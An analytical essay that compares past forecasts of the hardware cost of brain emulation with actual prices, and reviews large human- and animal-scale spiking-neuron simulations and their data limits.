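Forecasts of brain-scale hardware go back decades, and several of the predicted dates have passed. Most forecasters counted arithmetic operations. Their dates for the world's fastest computers were fairly accurate, but several of their dates for a machine at a fixed price were wrong by factors of thirty to a thousand.

### The roadmap's million-dollar table

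Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough memory or processing power to emulate a brain at each level of detail, assuming that Moore's law continued unchanged. They made two estimates for processing power, a cautious one from the prices of ordinary computers and an optimistic one from supercomputers.

| Level | Memory (TB) | Memory date | Operations per second | Date from ordinary computers | Date from supercomputers |
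|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 50 | 2008 or earlier | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Small molecules | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast of 2019 for spiking neurons is the one to check. Their requirement of 10¹⁸ operations per second assumes a clock-driven simulation that updates 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second. They also allowed ten operations per update, which would make the total 10¹⁹, so one of their entries is probably a mistake.

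The amount of arithmetic a million dollars buys depends on the precision, or the number of bits in each number. AI chips have special units that multiply matrices of 16-bit or shorter numbers very quickly, but a brain model that adds up scattered synapses can't easily use them. The next table uses the system prices given earlier, list prices for the consumer cards, and the makers' peak speeds. A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

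| Hardware | Year | Precision | Petaflop/s for $1 million | Short of 10¹⁸ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 servers with V100s | 2019 | 64-bit | 0.42 | 2,400 |
| | | 32-bit | 0.84 | 1,200 |
| | | 16-bit matrix | 6.7 | 150 |
| RTX 2080 Ti cards | 2019 | 32-bit | 13 | 75 |
| Vera Rubin racks | 2026 | 64-bit | 0.26 | 3,800 |
| | | 32-bit | 1.0 | 970 |
| | | 16-bit matrix | 32 | 32 |
| RTX 5090 cards | 2026 | 32-bit | 52 | 19 |

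At 32 bits, the usual precision for brain models, a million dollars' worth of servers was about 1,200 times too slow in 2019. Nvidia's newest racks are still almost 1,000 times too slow, because Nvidia has focused mostly on speeding up arithmetic on shorter numbers. The forecast would have been wrong even if it had counted only the chips and not the servers. Carlsmith, in a study for Open Philanthropy, estimated that a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a million dollars' worth of chips would have been 100 times too slow even with 16-bit numbers.

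The pattern is much the same for supercomputers at 64-bit precision. Japan's Fugaku, which reached about 440 petaflop/s in 2020, had a budget of about $1 billion including development, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is 0.44 petaflop/s per million dollars. The largest American machines planned at the time were priced at $600 million each. One of them, El Capitan, runs at 1,809 petaflop/s, or about 3 petaflop/s per million dollars.

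The size of a forecast's error can change by a factor of more than a hundred depending only on the numerical precision at which computing speed is measured. Lux, a new American machine, performs 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits and 40,000 petaflop/s at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

#### A hundredfold pricing error

Most of the error in the 2019 forecast comes from a wrong starting price for computing, not from how fast computers improved. In their appendix on computer trends, Sandberg and Bostrom calibrated supercomputer prices on Roadrunner, which reached about one petaflop/s in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. Their formula starts from 10.26 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 and grows tenfold every 3.7 years, which gives 10¹⁸ operations per second for $1 million in 2026. The formula gives 2019 only if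 Roadrunner's full petaflop/s is treated as having cost $1 million. Starting from that mistaken price also reproduces the column's dates of 2033 and 2044, so the error affects those dates too.

With the correct price, the formula predicts 9.6 petaflop/s for $1 million in mid-2019. The DGX-1 provided 0.84 petaflop/s for $1 million at 32-bit precision, so the trend was too optimistic by a factor of about 11. The pricing error accounts for the remaining factor of about 100.

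The forecast that the fastest machine at any price would reach 1,000 petaflop/s in 2019 was not far off. The leader that June, the American machine Summit, ran at 149 petaflop/s, and Frontier passed 1,000 in 2022. The gap has widened since then. Extending Roadrunner's trend gives nearly 100,000 petaflop/s by November 2026, but the leader, China's LineShine, runs at 2,198, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Sandberg and Bostrom also fitted a trend to the 500th-fastest machine, which implies about 450 petaflop/s, almost 160 times the actual figure of 2.9.

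The shortage of parts explains some of the recent slowdown. TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 machines on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the ranking's compilers think growth has moved to AI data centres, whose owners buy up the memory and other components. But the fastest machine was already a factor of seven below the trend in 2019, years before the shortage.

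#### The cautious column and the memory column

The dates from ordinary computers have held up much better. That trend implied 0.2 petaflop/s for $1 million in 2019 and 3 petaflop/s in late 2026. The DGX-1 offered four times as much performance per dollar as the trend implied, and consumer graphics cards offered about 60 times as much in 2019 and 17 times as much in 2026. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate over whether graphics cards already offered a billion operations per second for about 20 cents, and said that emulation might become much cheaper if it could run on them. An RTX 5090 costs about 2 cents per billion operations per second.

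They also suggested subtracting 19.1 years from the dates in this column for a project with $1 billion to spend, which moves the date for spiking neurons from 2042 to 2023. The Frontier supercomputer reached the computing power needed in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

The forecasts in the memory column were far too optimistic, although Sandberg and Bostrom considered memory the easier problem. Buying 8,000 terabytes for $1 million requires a price of 12.5 cents per gigabyte. The rates of decline that Bergal found for the 2010s imply that memory still cost about $4 to $6 per gigabyte in 2019, or 35 to 50 times too much. The late-2026 contract price of about $27 is more than 200 times too high.

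The roadmap's arithmetic requirement was also much higher than an event-driven program needs. If each of the 10¹⁵ connections carries one spike per second and each spike takes four operations to process, the connections need 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1/250 of the figure in the roadmap's table. In 2019, a million dollars' worth of RTX 2080 Ti cards exceeded that on paper, but together they held only 11 terabytes of memory, about 1/700 of what the roadmap required.

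### IBM's human-scale extrapolation

In 2007 a team at IBM ran what it called a rat-scale model, with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, on 32,768 processors of a BlueGene/L supercomputer. The program, described in *FAQs and Summary* (Modha 2007), updated neurons every millisecond and synapses only when a spike arrived, much like the reference case, but it also simulated learning at the synapses. The synapses took 16 bytes each and nearly filled the machine's 8 terabytes of memory. The program took nine seconds to simulate one second of activity at an average of one spike per neuron per second, a speed the team called near real time.

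Modha then estimated the hardware needed to simulate the human cortex. He put the cortex at 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as in the model, and multiplied the machine's speed and memory by 400. This raised the speed from 92 teraflop/s to 36.8 petaflop/s and the memory from 8 terabytes to 3.2 petabytes. He also estimated that communication between processors would require about 2 petabytes per second, but gave no date or price.

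The arithmetic figure reflects the design of BlueGene/L, scaled up, more than the needs of a brain. It allows about 200 operations per synapse per second, while a simple synaptic event needs about four. It also assumes the same ninefold slowdown, so a real-time simulation would need either nine times the arithmetic or better software.

Modha's communication figure doesn't follow from its stated assumptions. If 22 billion neurons each fire once a second and send 66-byte messages to 8,000 targets, the total is nearly 12 petabytes per second, six times Modha's figure. Real programs need far less bandwidth than either figure because they send one message per machine instead of one per synapse.

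Modha's list omits memory bandwidth, but we can estimate it from his figures. The program updated each synapse twice per spike cycle, once when the sending neuron fired and once when the receiving neuron did. Reading and rewriting 16 bytes in each update, for 176 trillion synapses, takes about 11 petabytes per second.

Later supercomputers met Modha's three requirements at different times. China's Tianhe-2 met the arithmetic requirement in 2013, with a peak of 55 petaflop/s. Enough memory came seven years later with Fugaku, which has 4.9 petabytes. It is the oldest machine with more than the required 3.2 petabytes on the June 2025 Graph500 list, which ranks computers by how fast they search large networks. Fugaku's network can also carry roughly 6 petabytes per second out of its nodes, so it met all three requirements, but it cost about a thousand times the million-dollar budget.

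The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has since grown. At least 50 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list exceed 36.8 petaflop/s. Lux has more than eight times that much arithmetic but only 1.1 petabytes of HBM. At 32-bit precision, about 350 RTX 5090 cards would supply the arithmetic in Modha's estimate for roughly $700,000. Ordinary servers with 3.2 petabytes of memory would cost about $110 million.

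IBM's next attempt was much slower than the extrapolation might suggest. Modha (2012), in *1014*, reports a simulation with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time, on a computer with roughly half the arithmetic capacity and memory he had called for in 2007. The comparison is loose because the team was by then simulating the design of a brain-inspired chip and used a different program.

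### Measuring the brain in traversed edges

AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure closer to what an emulation does. The Graph500 benchmark measures TEPS by building a large random network of points joined by edges. The computer starts at one point and finds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges divided by the time taken. The computer spends most of that time fetching small pieces of data from unpredictable places, both in memory and on other machines.

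If a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge, the brain's score in traversed edges per second (TEPS) is its number of synaptic events per second. AI Impacts estimated this at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The low end corresponds to 180 trillion synapses at 0.1 spikes per second, and the high end to 320 trillion synapses at two. The reference case of 100 trillion TEPS falls within this range.

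In 2015, hardware that could perform a billion traversed edges per second (TEPS) cost about $11,000 to buy, or 26 cents an hour over five years including energy. A computer that matched the brain in TEPS would therefore have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

Computers have since reached most of the range estimated for the brain. Fugaku led the June 2025 list with 204 trillion TEPS, its eleventh win in a row according to RIKEN (2025), which runs it. Seven other machines on that list exceeded the low estimate of 18 trillion. NVIDIA reports that a cluster of 8,192 H100s doubled the record to 410 trillion in November 2025. The cluster belongs to the cloud company CoreWeave, so anyone could in principle rent one like it.

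The price has fallen far more slowly than AI Impacts expected. At $2 per H100 per hour, the record cluster costs about $16,000 an hour, or 4 cents per billion TEPS. At that rate, matching the brain's range costs about $700 to $26,000 an hour. The predicted tenfold fall every four years would have brought this down to between $12 and $440 by then, so the forecast was off by a factor of nearly 60. For purchase prices, it was off by a factor of about 34. If each H100 cost $50,000 including its share of the servers and network, a billion TEPS cost $1,000, compared with the $29 that the trend implied. By either measure, the price has taken ten years or more to fall tenfold.

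Software accounted for part of even that fall. In June 2025 one cluster of H100 servers scored 94 billion TEPS per server, and another running a different program scored 248 billion. The November record works out at 400 billion. Graph500 results therefore depend heavily on how much effort programmers put into the search, and an emulation would need similar effort of its own.

The benchmark is also easier than an emulation because the fastest programs don't examine every edge. Once they find that the search has already reached one of a point's neighbours, they can skip the point's other edges, which still count towards the score. An emulation has to deliver every spike, even to neurons that have just received thousands of others. The network in the record run was also sparser than a brain, with about 16 edges per point, and its 35 trillion edges are about a third of the number of synapses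 in the reference case.

The record cluster had about 27 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 67 bytes for every edge it counted. At that rate, the reference case would need nearly 7 petabytes per second instead of 1 petabyte per second. This estimate is rough because the network, not memory, may have limited the cluster's speed, and the program skipped many edges. Still, it suggests that a petabyte per second leaves little margin for scattered reads.

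### Three dollars an hour

A few months before it published those prices, AI Impacts produced a figure more than a thousand times lower. Grace (2015) began with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that emulating a brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ computer instructions per second. She used a formula from the 2008 roadmap to convert this to 3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. At her group's price of about $10⁻¹³ per hour for each operation per second, running a brain would cost about $3 an hour.

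The two estimates differ mainly in the price of the unit. AI Impacts' TEPS range is 0.6 to 21 times Moravec's number of operations. But an hour of one TEPS cost 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ dollars, about 2,600 times as much as an hour of one operation per second. Multiplied together, these ratios explain why AI Impacts' range of $4,700 to $170,000 is roughly 1,600 to 56,000 times Moravec's $3.

Traversing edges is slow compared with arithmetic because a processor can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch one scattered record. The size of the gap depends on the machine's design. Among current supercomputers, Fugaku performs about 2,200 operations for every edge it can traverse, Aurora 15,000 and Frontier 46,000. A forecast based on arithmetic speed would therefore overrate Frontier's ability to move spikes about twentyfold compared with Fugaku's.

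Moravec estimated the computing needed to reproduce the brain's abilities. He worked out how many instructions a robot's vision program needs to match the retina, then scaled up to the whole brain. His estimate doesn't allow for storing or updating individual synapses, so $3 an hour was never a realistic price for an emulation, even if he was right about robots.

Grace made a more relevant forecast by applying her prices to the roadmap's levels of detail. The spiking network's 10¹⁸ operations per second would have cost $100,000 an hour in 2015. With prices falling tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour, a worker's wage, in 2027. In 2026, running that many operations on H100s rented at $2 an hour would cost about $30,000 an hour at 32 bits, or $2,000 with 16-bit matrices. Both are too far above $100 for the forecast to come true by 2027 on this kind of hardware.

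### The dates of Moravec and Bostrom

In the late 1990s Moravec predicted that computers with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2009 he moved the date to about 2029 to 2039 because prices were falling more slowly. His first forecast may have been more accurate. If Grace's conversion is right, 100 million MIPS is equivalent to 30 teraflop/s, and Nvidia's RTX 3080 card offered that for $699 in 2020. An ordinary processor at that price is still far slower.

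In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom gave two estimates of the computing speed a brain requires. He expected computers to reach the lower, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and the higher, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024, but he did not forecast their price. The fastest supercomputers reached those speeds in 2005 and 2018. The higher estimate assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second, which may be a hundred times too often.

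### Requirement, trend or measure

| Forecast | Requirement | Assumed growth | Predicted date or price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ instructions/s for $1,000 | Computing per dollar | 2020s | Roughly met by graphics cards in 2020 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ operations/s at any price | Moore's law | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Modha, 2007 | 36.8 petaflop/s, 3.2 PB, 2 PB/s | None | None | Met in 2020 for about $1 billion |
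| Roadmap, supercomputers | 10¹⁸ operations/s for $1 million | Tenfold in 3.7 years | 2019 | 1,200 times short at 32 bits |
| Roadmap, ordinary computers | 10¹⁸ operations/s for $1 million | Tenfold in 6.4 years | 2042 | Graphics cards ahead of the trend |
| Roadmap, memory | 8,000 TB for $1 million | Tenfold in 4.8 years | 2019 | 35–50 times short |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 18–640 trillion TEPS | Tenfold in 4 years | $12–$440 an hour in late 2025 | $700–$26,000 an hour |
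| Grace, 2015 | 10¹⁸ operations/s | Tenfold in 4 years | $100 an hour in 2027 | $30,000 an hour at 32 bits in 2026 |

Forecasters overestimated the hardware requirements more often than they underestimated them, at least for simple neurons. Those who assumed that a simulation would update every synapse at every step, or that neurons would fire at very high rates, budgeted for a hundred or more times the arithmetic that an event-driven program needs. If that had been their only mistake, suitable machines would have arrived earlier than they predicted.

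Errors in the trend were in the opposite direction and were largest where forecasters lacked good price data. For its supercomputer dates, the roadmap treated the speed of a whole machine as if it were speed per dollar. AI Impacts used the fall in the price of arithmetic to estimate the fall in the price of TEPS. Using growth in bandwidth per device to predict bandwidth per dollar is the same kind of substitution.

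The forecasters' choice to count arithmetic mattered most, because a forecast could be right about operations per second and still describe a machine with too little memory. Sandberg and Bostrom could have made a bandwidth forecast in 2008, since they listed Fiala's estimate of 256,000 terabytes per second, for 100 trillion synapses updated every 10 milliseconds. A million dollars' worth of Vera Rubin hardware provides about 1/1,700 of that bandwidth.

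## What human-scale simulations have run on and what they lacked

The closest anyone has come to running the reference case is a model with 86 billion neurons, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built from brain scans of one of its members. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran it on 14,012 graphics processors and needed at least 65 seconds to compute one second of activity. The machine's rated memory bandwidth was high enough to do this in about one second. Other large simulations have also run slower than their bandwidth would allow, by similar or larger factors, and none of them reproduces the wiring of an actual human brain.

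### The Fudan model

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple kind used in the reference case, but gives each one four synaptic currents, one per receptor type. Neurons in the cortex have 1,000 inputs on average, and those in the cerebellum have 100. The synapses never change. In the timed runs, the program updated every neuron once per millisecond.

The processors have 224 terabytes of memory in total. Each can move 819 gigabytes per second, for a total of 11.5 petabytes per second. A companion paper on performance (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, in *Digital Twin Brain*) gives 1 terabyte per second for each processor. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 times per second and 119 seconds at 30.

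Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses, but the inputs they list for each neuron add up to only 23.9 trillion connections, almost exactly half. They probably count each connection twice, because an excitatory connection acts through two receptor types (AMPA and NMDA) and an inhibitory one through two others. If so, the model has about a quarter of the connections in the reference case and up to 9.4 bytes of memory for each, twice the figure calculated from the published count.

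*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) says that the Fudan model doesn't store individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that record the source neuron, type and weight of every connection. About nine bytes would be just enough for such a record, so Lu and colleagues' account is plausible.

### Where the time went

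With eight bytes per synaptic event and 16 bytes of state per neuron, the traffic formulas give 4.1 petabytes per second at 7 spikes per second, so the machine should have needed about 0.4 seconds for each simulated second. Including the extra synaptic currents and each neuron's many fixed parameters raises that to about one second. The real run was therefore 60 to 180 times slower than the machine's bandwidth allowed.

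Most of the delay had little to do with the number of spikes. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second added 54 seconds of computing per simulated second, or 2.3 seconds for each additional spike per second. Extrapolating to zero spikes leaves about 50 seconds, so even a silent network would have run about 50 times slower than real time. Updating the neurons should take only about 1 of the 50 milliseconds spent computing each millisecond of activity.

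The rest was probably communication and waiting. Spikes travel from a graphics processor to its server's main memory, across the network to another server and then into a second graphics processor. Each message needs its own thread, and no processor can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. In a separate test, the slowest processor took 1.6 times as long as the average.

Lu and colleagues had already worked hard to reduce these delays. They placed strongly connected neurons on the same processor, which cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half. They also divided the processors into groups, with certain members of each group forwarding messages to the others. This reduces the number of partners each processor must contact to roughly its square root, or about 120 if each would otherwise contact all the others.

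The overhead of handling so many separate messages seems to explain the slowdown better than limited interconnect bandwidth, which Schons blames. In their performance paper, Lu and colleagues measured spikes moving between servers at 0.8 to 1.4 gigabytes per second, while each server's network connection can carry 25. Even if all four processors in a server had sent at that rate at once, they would have used less than a quarter of the connection's capacity.

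Lu and colleagues also blame scattered reads, which explain part of the time each spike takes. In their timings, each additional synaptic event took as long as moving about 1,100 bytes. If an event touches four separate 64-byte blocks, scattered reads account for about a quarter of that time.

Arithmetic speed was not the limit, since the program's main steps ran at between 0.02 and 1.4 percent of the processors' peak. Wang and Aimone (2024) note in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that the machine has about a tenth of the arithmetic speed of an exascale computer (one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second) and that the model has about a tenth of the brain's synapses. They infer that today's largest computers are roughly powerful enough to include every synapse. They may be right about size, since Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses need about nine times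 the hardware, but such a model would not necessarily run in real time.

### Other large runs

The table compares the Fudan model with four other runs. "Predicted" is how many seconds each simulated second should take if memory bandwidth is the only limit, and "measured" is how many it took. The prices are rough. Those for the Japanese supercomputers K and Fugaku cover the whole machine, including development. The Fudan price is based on an assumed $5,000 per processor, including its share of the server and network, and the V100 price is based on that of Nvidia's DGX-1.

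| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Bandwidth | Predicted (s) | Measured (s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST on K, 2014 | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | 1.3 PB | 5.3 PB/s | 0.2 | 2,482 | Over $1 billion |
| Layered cortex on K, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 1.0 PB | 4.1 PB/s | 0.7 | 322 | Over $1 billion |
| Fudan model | 86 billion | 24 trillion connections | 0.22 PB | 11.5 PB/s | 0.4–0.7 | 65–119 | $70 million |
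| Macaque visual cortex on 32 V100s, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 0.5 TB | 29 TB/s | 0.1 | 15 | $0.6 million |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 4.9 PB | 163 PB/s | 0.01 | 32 | $1 billion |

The first four runs used point neurons. The predictions assume 5 spikes per second for the NEST run and 10 for the macaque model.

The two runs on the K computer show how much performance depends on software. The 2019 program simulated more than twice as many synapses as NEST had, used fewer nodes, and ran almost eight times faster. It divided a sheet of cortex into tiles and gave each node one tile, so most spikes travelled only a short distance. NEST had scattered its neurons across the whole machine. The models also differ in other ways, so the placement of neurons may not account for the whole improvement.

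Large networks can run in real time if their wiring is regular enough. A model of a cat's cerebellum with a billion neurons, included in Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, took 0.78 seconds per simulated second on a Japanese machine with 1,280 processors. The cerebellum repeats the same small circuit, with mostly local connections. Lu and colleagues also tried an artificial brain in which each small block of tissue connected to only two neighbours, and it ran much faster than their realistic one. Real-time speed is therefore harder to reach with the long, irregular connections of the cortex.

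#### NEST on graphics processors

Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model with NEST GPU, a version of NEST for graphics processors. Each of the 32 V100s held one area of the visual cortex. Knight and Nowotny had run the same model, in a quieter state, on a single graphics card, which took about 460 seconds per simulated second. The 32 processors were about 31 times as fast as that one card, nearly in proportion to their number.

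The macaque run is the only one in the table that cost less than a million dollars, but its network was tiny. Buying enough V100s to hold a hundred trillion synapses the same way would cost about $2.5 billion.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a random network on up to 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 processors. Each processor held 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses, so the largest network had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. They project that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, the exascale supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. That would match the number of synapses in the reference case and roughly the number of neurons outside the cerebellum.

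To estimate the requirements of simulations larger than they could run, Golosio and colleagues used four processors, each of which built its own share of the larger network as though the others existed. This shows whether the network fits in memory and how long it takes to build, but not how fast it would run, because the neurons never fire.

JUPITER has about 24,000 processors with 96 gigabytes of HBM each, or roughly 2.3 petabytes in total. That allows 23 bytes for each of the hundred trillion synapses, which is close to the most that the A100 runs could have used. JUPITER's memory bandwidth of 94 petabytes per second should easily handle the memory traffic, but the links between its processors would limit the speed. In the random-network runs, every processor received every spike. If 20 billion neurons fired 8 times per second and each spike took four bytes, each processor would have to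 receive 640 gigabytes per second over a connection that carries 25, so the links alone would make the simulation about 26 times slower than real time.

JUPITER's budget is about €500 million, including several years of operation, which is more than 500 times the cost of the forecast's million-dollar machine.

#### A detailed mouse cortex

An American and Japanese team that included the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, ran the 2025 simulation on Fugaku. Their model was far more detailed than the others because it divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Even with 500 compartments per neuron, updated every 0.1 milliseconds, the simulation would need less than 1 percent of Fugaku's memory bandwidth. Fugaku has so many nodes that each holds only about 60 neurons. Most of their data probably fits in the node's caches, so more memory bandwidth would hardly help.

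The human brain has about 1,900 times as many neurons outside the cerebellum as this model. Simulating them with the same number of neurons per node would take 1,900 Fugakus, which would cost nearly $2 trillion, and the simulation would still run at about 1/32 of real time.

### Neuromorphic machines

Hala Point, Intel's neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computer, has 1,152 chips. Intel says the machine has a memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second and can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than a brain.

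It would take 780 Hala Point machines to hold a hundred trillion synapses. Together they could move about 12,500 petabytes per second, while the reference case needs about one. They would contain 900,000 chips, so a million-dollar budget would allow $1.11 per chip. Intel built Hala Point for research and has not published a price, but any processor of that size costs more than $1.11 to make.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, comes closer to the balance the reference case needs. Each chip has 152 small processor cores and can store synapses in about 2 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM beside it. A petabyte would take 500,000 chips, so the million dollars would allow $2 for each chip and its memory. At late-2026 prices, 2 gigabytes of server memory alone costs about $54.

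Lu and colleagues think such machines might one day support human-scale models, but say the machines lack the hardware resources and would also have difficulty with the brain's uneven long-range connections.

### What the same model would cost now

The Fudan machine cost about 70 times the budget, ran at least 65 times too slowly and held about a quarter of the reference case's connections. Ordinary servers with 224 terabytes of memory would cost less, about $7.6 million in late 2026 or $2.7 million at memory prices from before the shortage.

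Those servers would move about 0.13 petabytes per second, so at 7 spikes per second the model would run at least 30 times slower than real time. Running 30 times slower would still be twice as fast as the Fudan run, with about 1/85 of the bandwidth. Reaching that speed would require software that wasted almost no bandwidth, and no program for a network of this size has come close. For now, better software would probably speed up large brain models more than additional bandwidth would.

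### Statistical wiring

None of these human-scale models is an emulation of a person. The Fudan model is the most personal, because the team used scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of the paper's authors. They divided his brain into 23,863 blocks, each 3 millimetres wide, and set the number of neurons in each block according to its amount of grey matter. A type of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres gave the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another, but it can't show which way the signals go.

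The program then chose the individual connections at random. A typical block of cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons, and the scans don't show which of them connect to which. Running the program again with different random numbers would have produced a different network that fitted the scans equally well. The connections between layers of the cortex follow data from cats.

Lu and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's activity matched Feng's functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The average correlation between model and scan was 0.93 while he rested. Because the procedure corrects the model as each new image arrives, this correlation shows that the model can follow the data, but not that it would behave like his brain without the corrections.

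A harder test used a task in which Feng rated how pleasant some pictures were. The team fitted the model's input to activity in his primary visual cortex and let the signals spread. The average correlation was 0.53 over the whole brain but only 0.35 in the brainstem. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring is realistic, but almost none about individual neurons. Feng's resting scan contained 400 images, or about 9.5 million measurements, while the model has 49.5 trillion parameters, about five million for every measurement.

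### Data as the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. Although they also want funders to pay for more data collection, research on small animals supports their conclusion. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons. Hardware has been sufficient for forty years, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm.

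The mouse is an even better test of the million-dollar forecast. Schons estimates that a simple mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and about 20 modern graphics processors. A million dollars buys Blackwell Ultra hardware with 5.2 terabytes, so a million-dollar machine for a simple mouse model already exists. No one has emulated a mouse because its brain hasn't been mapped.

A map of a human brain is much further away. Tracing a neuron costs about $100 in recent work on small animals, and that would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for a billion dollars. Schons expects software to take over most of the checking that people now do by hand, but he still extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human map.

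A map alone would not show how each neuron behaves. Researchers would ideally record the activity of every neuron in a living brain and then map the same brain after death. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see single spikes. Schons reports that the best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons, and only for a few minutes.

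The best optical recordings of larger brains sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Sampling all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would produce 860,000 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording a whole human brain this way would be another 85 years away. Current methods also can't reach most of the brain without damaging it. Researchers will therefore have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that such gaps could remain even with vastly more computing power, and that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

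Data collection is harder to plan without knowing how much detail an emulation needs. If glial cells or particular proteins turn out to matter, a map that leaves them out may be useless for emulation. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers can't go back to the same one for what they missed. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest first finding out which details matter in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect nearly everything.

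### The cost of fitting a model

Even with good data, somebody would have to find parameters that make the model's behavior match the recordings. This means running the model, comparing it with the data, changing the parameters and repeating this, perhaps a very large number of times. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this would cost for a human brain.

To avoid doing this at full scale, Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons and 100 inputs per neuron. They used it to estimate how synaptic strengths were distributed in each region, then drew the full model's strengths from those distributions. This works for a generic brain but not for an emulation of a particular person.

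Suppose fitting a human model took a million runs of ten simulated seconds. A machine running in real time would need 116 days. A million-dollar machine used for five years costs $23 an hour, so the work would cost about $64,000, compared with $2.6 million on the $42 million server machine. At the Fudan model's speed, the same work would take more than 20 years.

A million runs is only an illustration. Newer software can fit a model more efficiently by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, then improving all the parameters together. To do this, it works backwards through the run, which requires the state of the network at every step. For the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, these states take up about 270 gigabytes per simulated millisecond, or 2.7 petabytes for ten seconds. The program can save fewer states and recompute the rest, but this takes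 longer. Fitting a model could therefore require a larger machine than running it.

### Why cheap hardware would still matter

The price of hardware matters even though the data are lacking. Cheap machines would let researchers test many versions of a model, for example with and without dendrites, and find out which details change its behavior. This could reduce the data they have to collect. Much of that work will be on small brains, though, for which hardware is already cheap.

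Cheap machines help less with slow processes. Wang and Aimone point out that learning and many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so researchers need simulations that run much faster than real time. A thousand real-time machines can test a thousand treatments at once, but simulating a month of brain activity on any of them still takes a month.

Cheaper hardware would matter most after the first emulation exists. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest, and combine data from many people instead of copying one. Even a $40 million computer is a small expense next to that, so cheaper hardware would hardly bring the first emulation forward. But it would let emulations spread much faster, because copying the finished model costs almost nothing and each additional copy needs only a machine to run on.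 Machines for a thousand copies would cost about $40 billion at late-2026 prices, perhaps as much as creating the first emulation, and $1 billion at the forecast's price.
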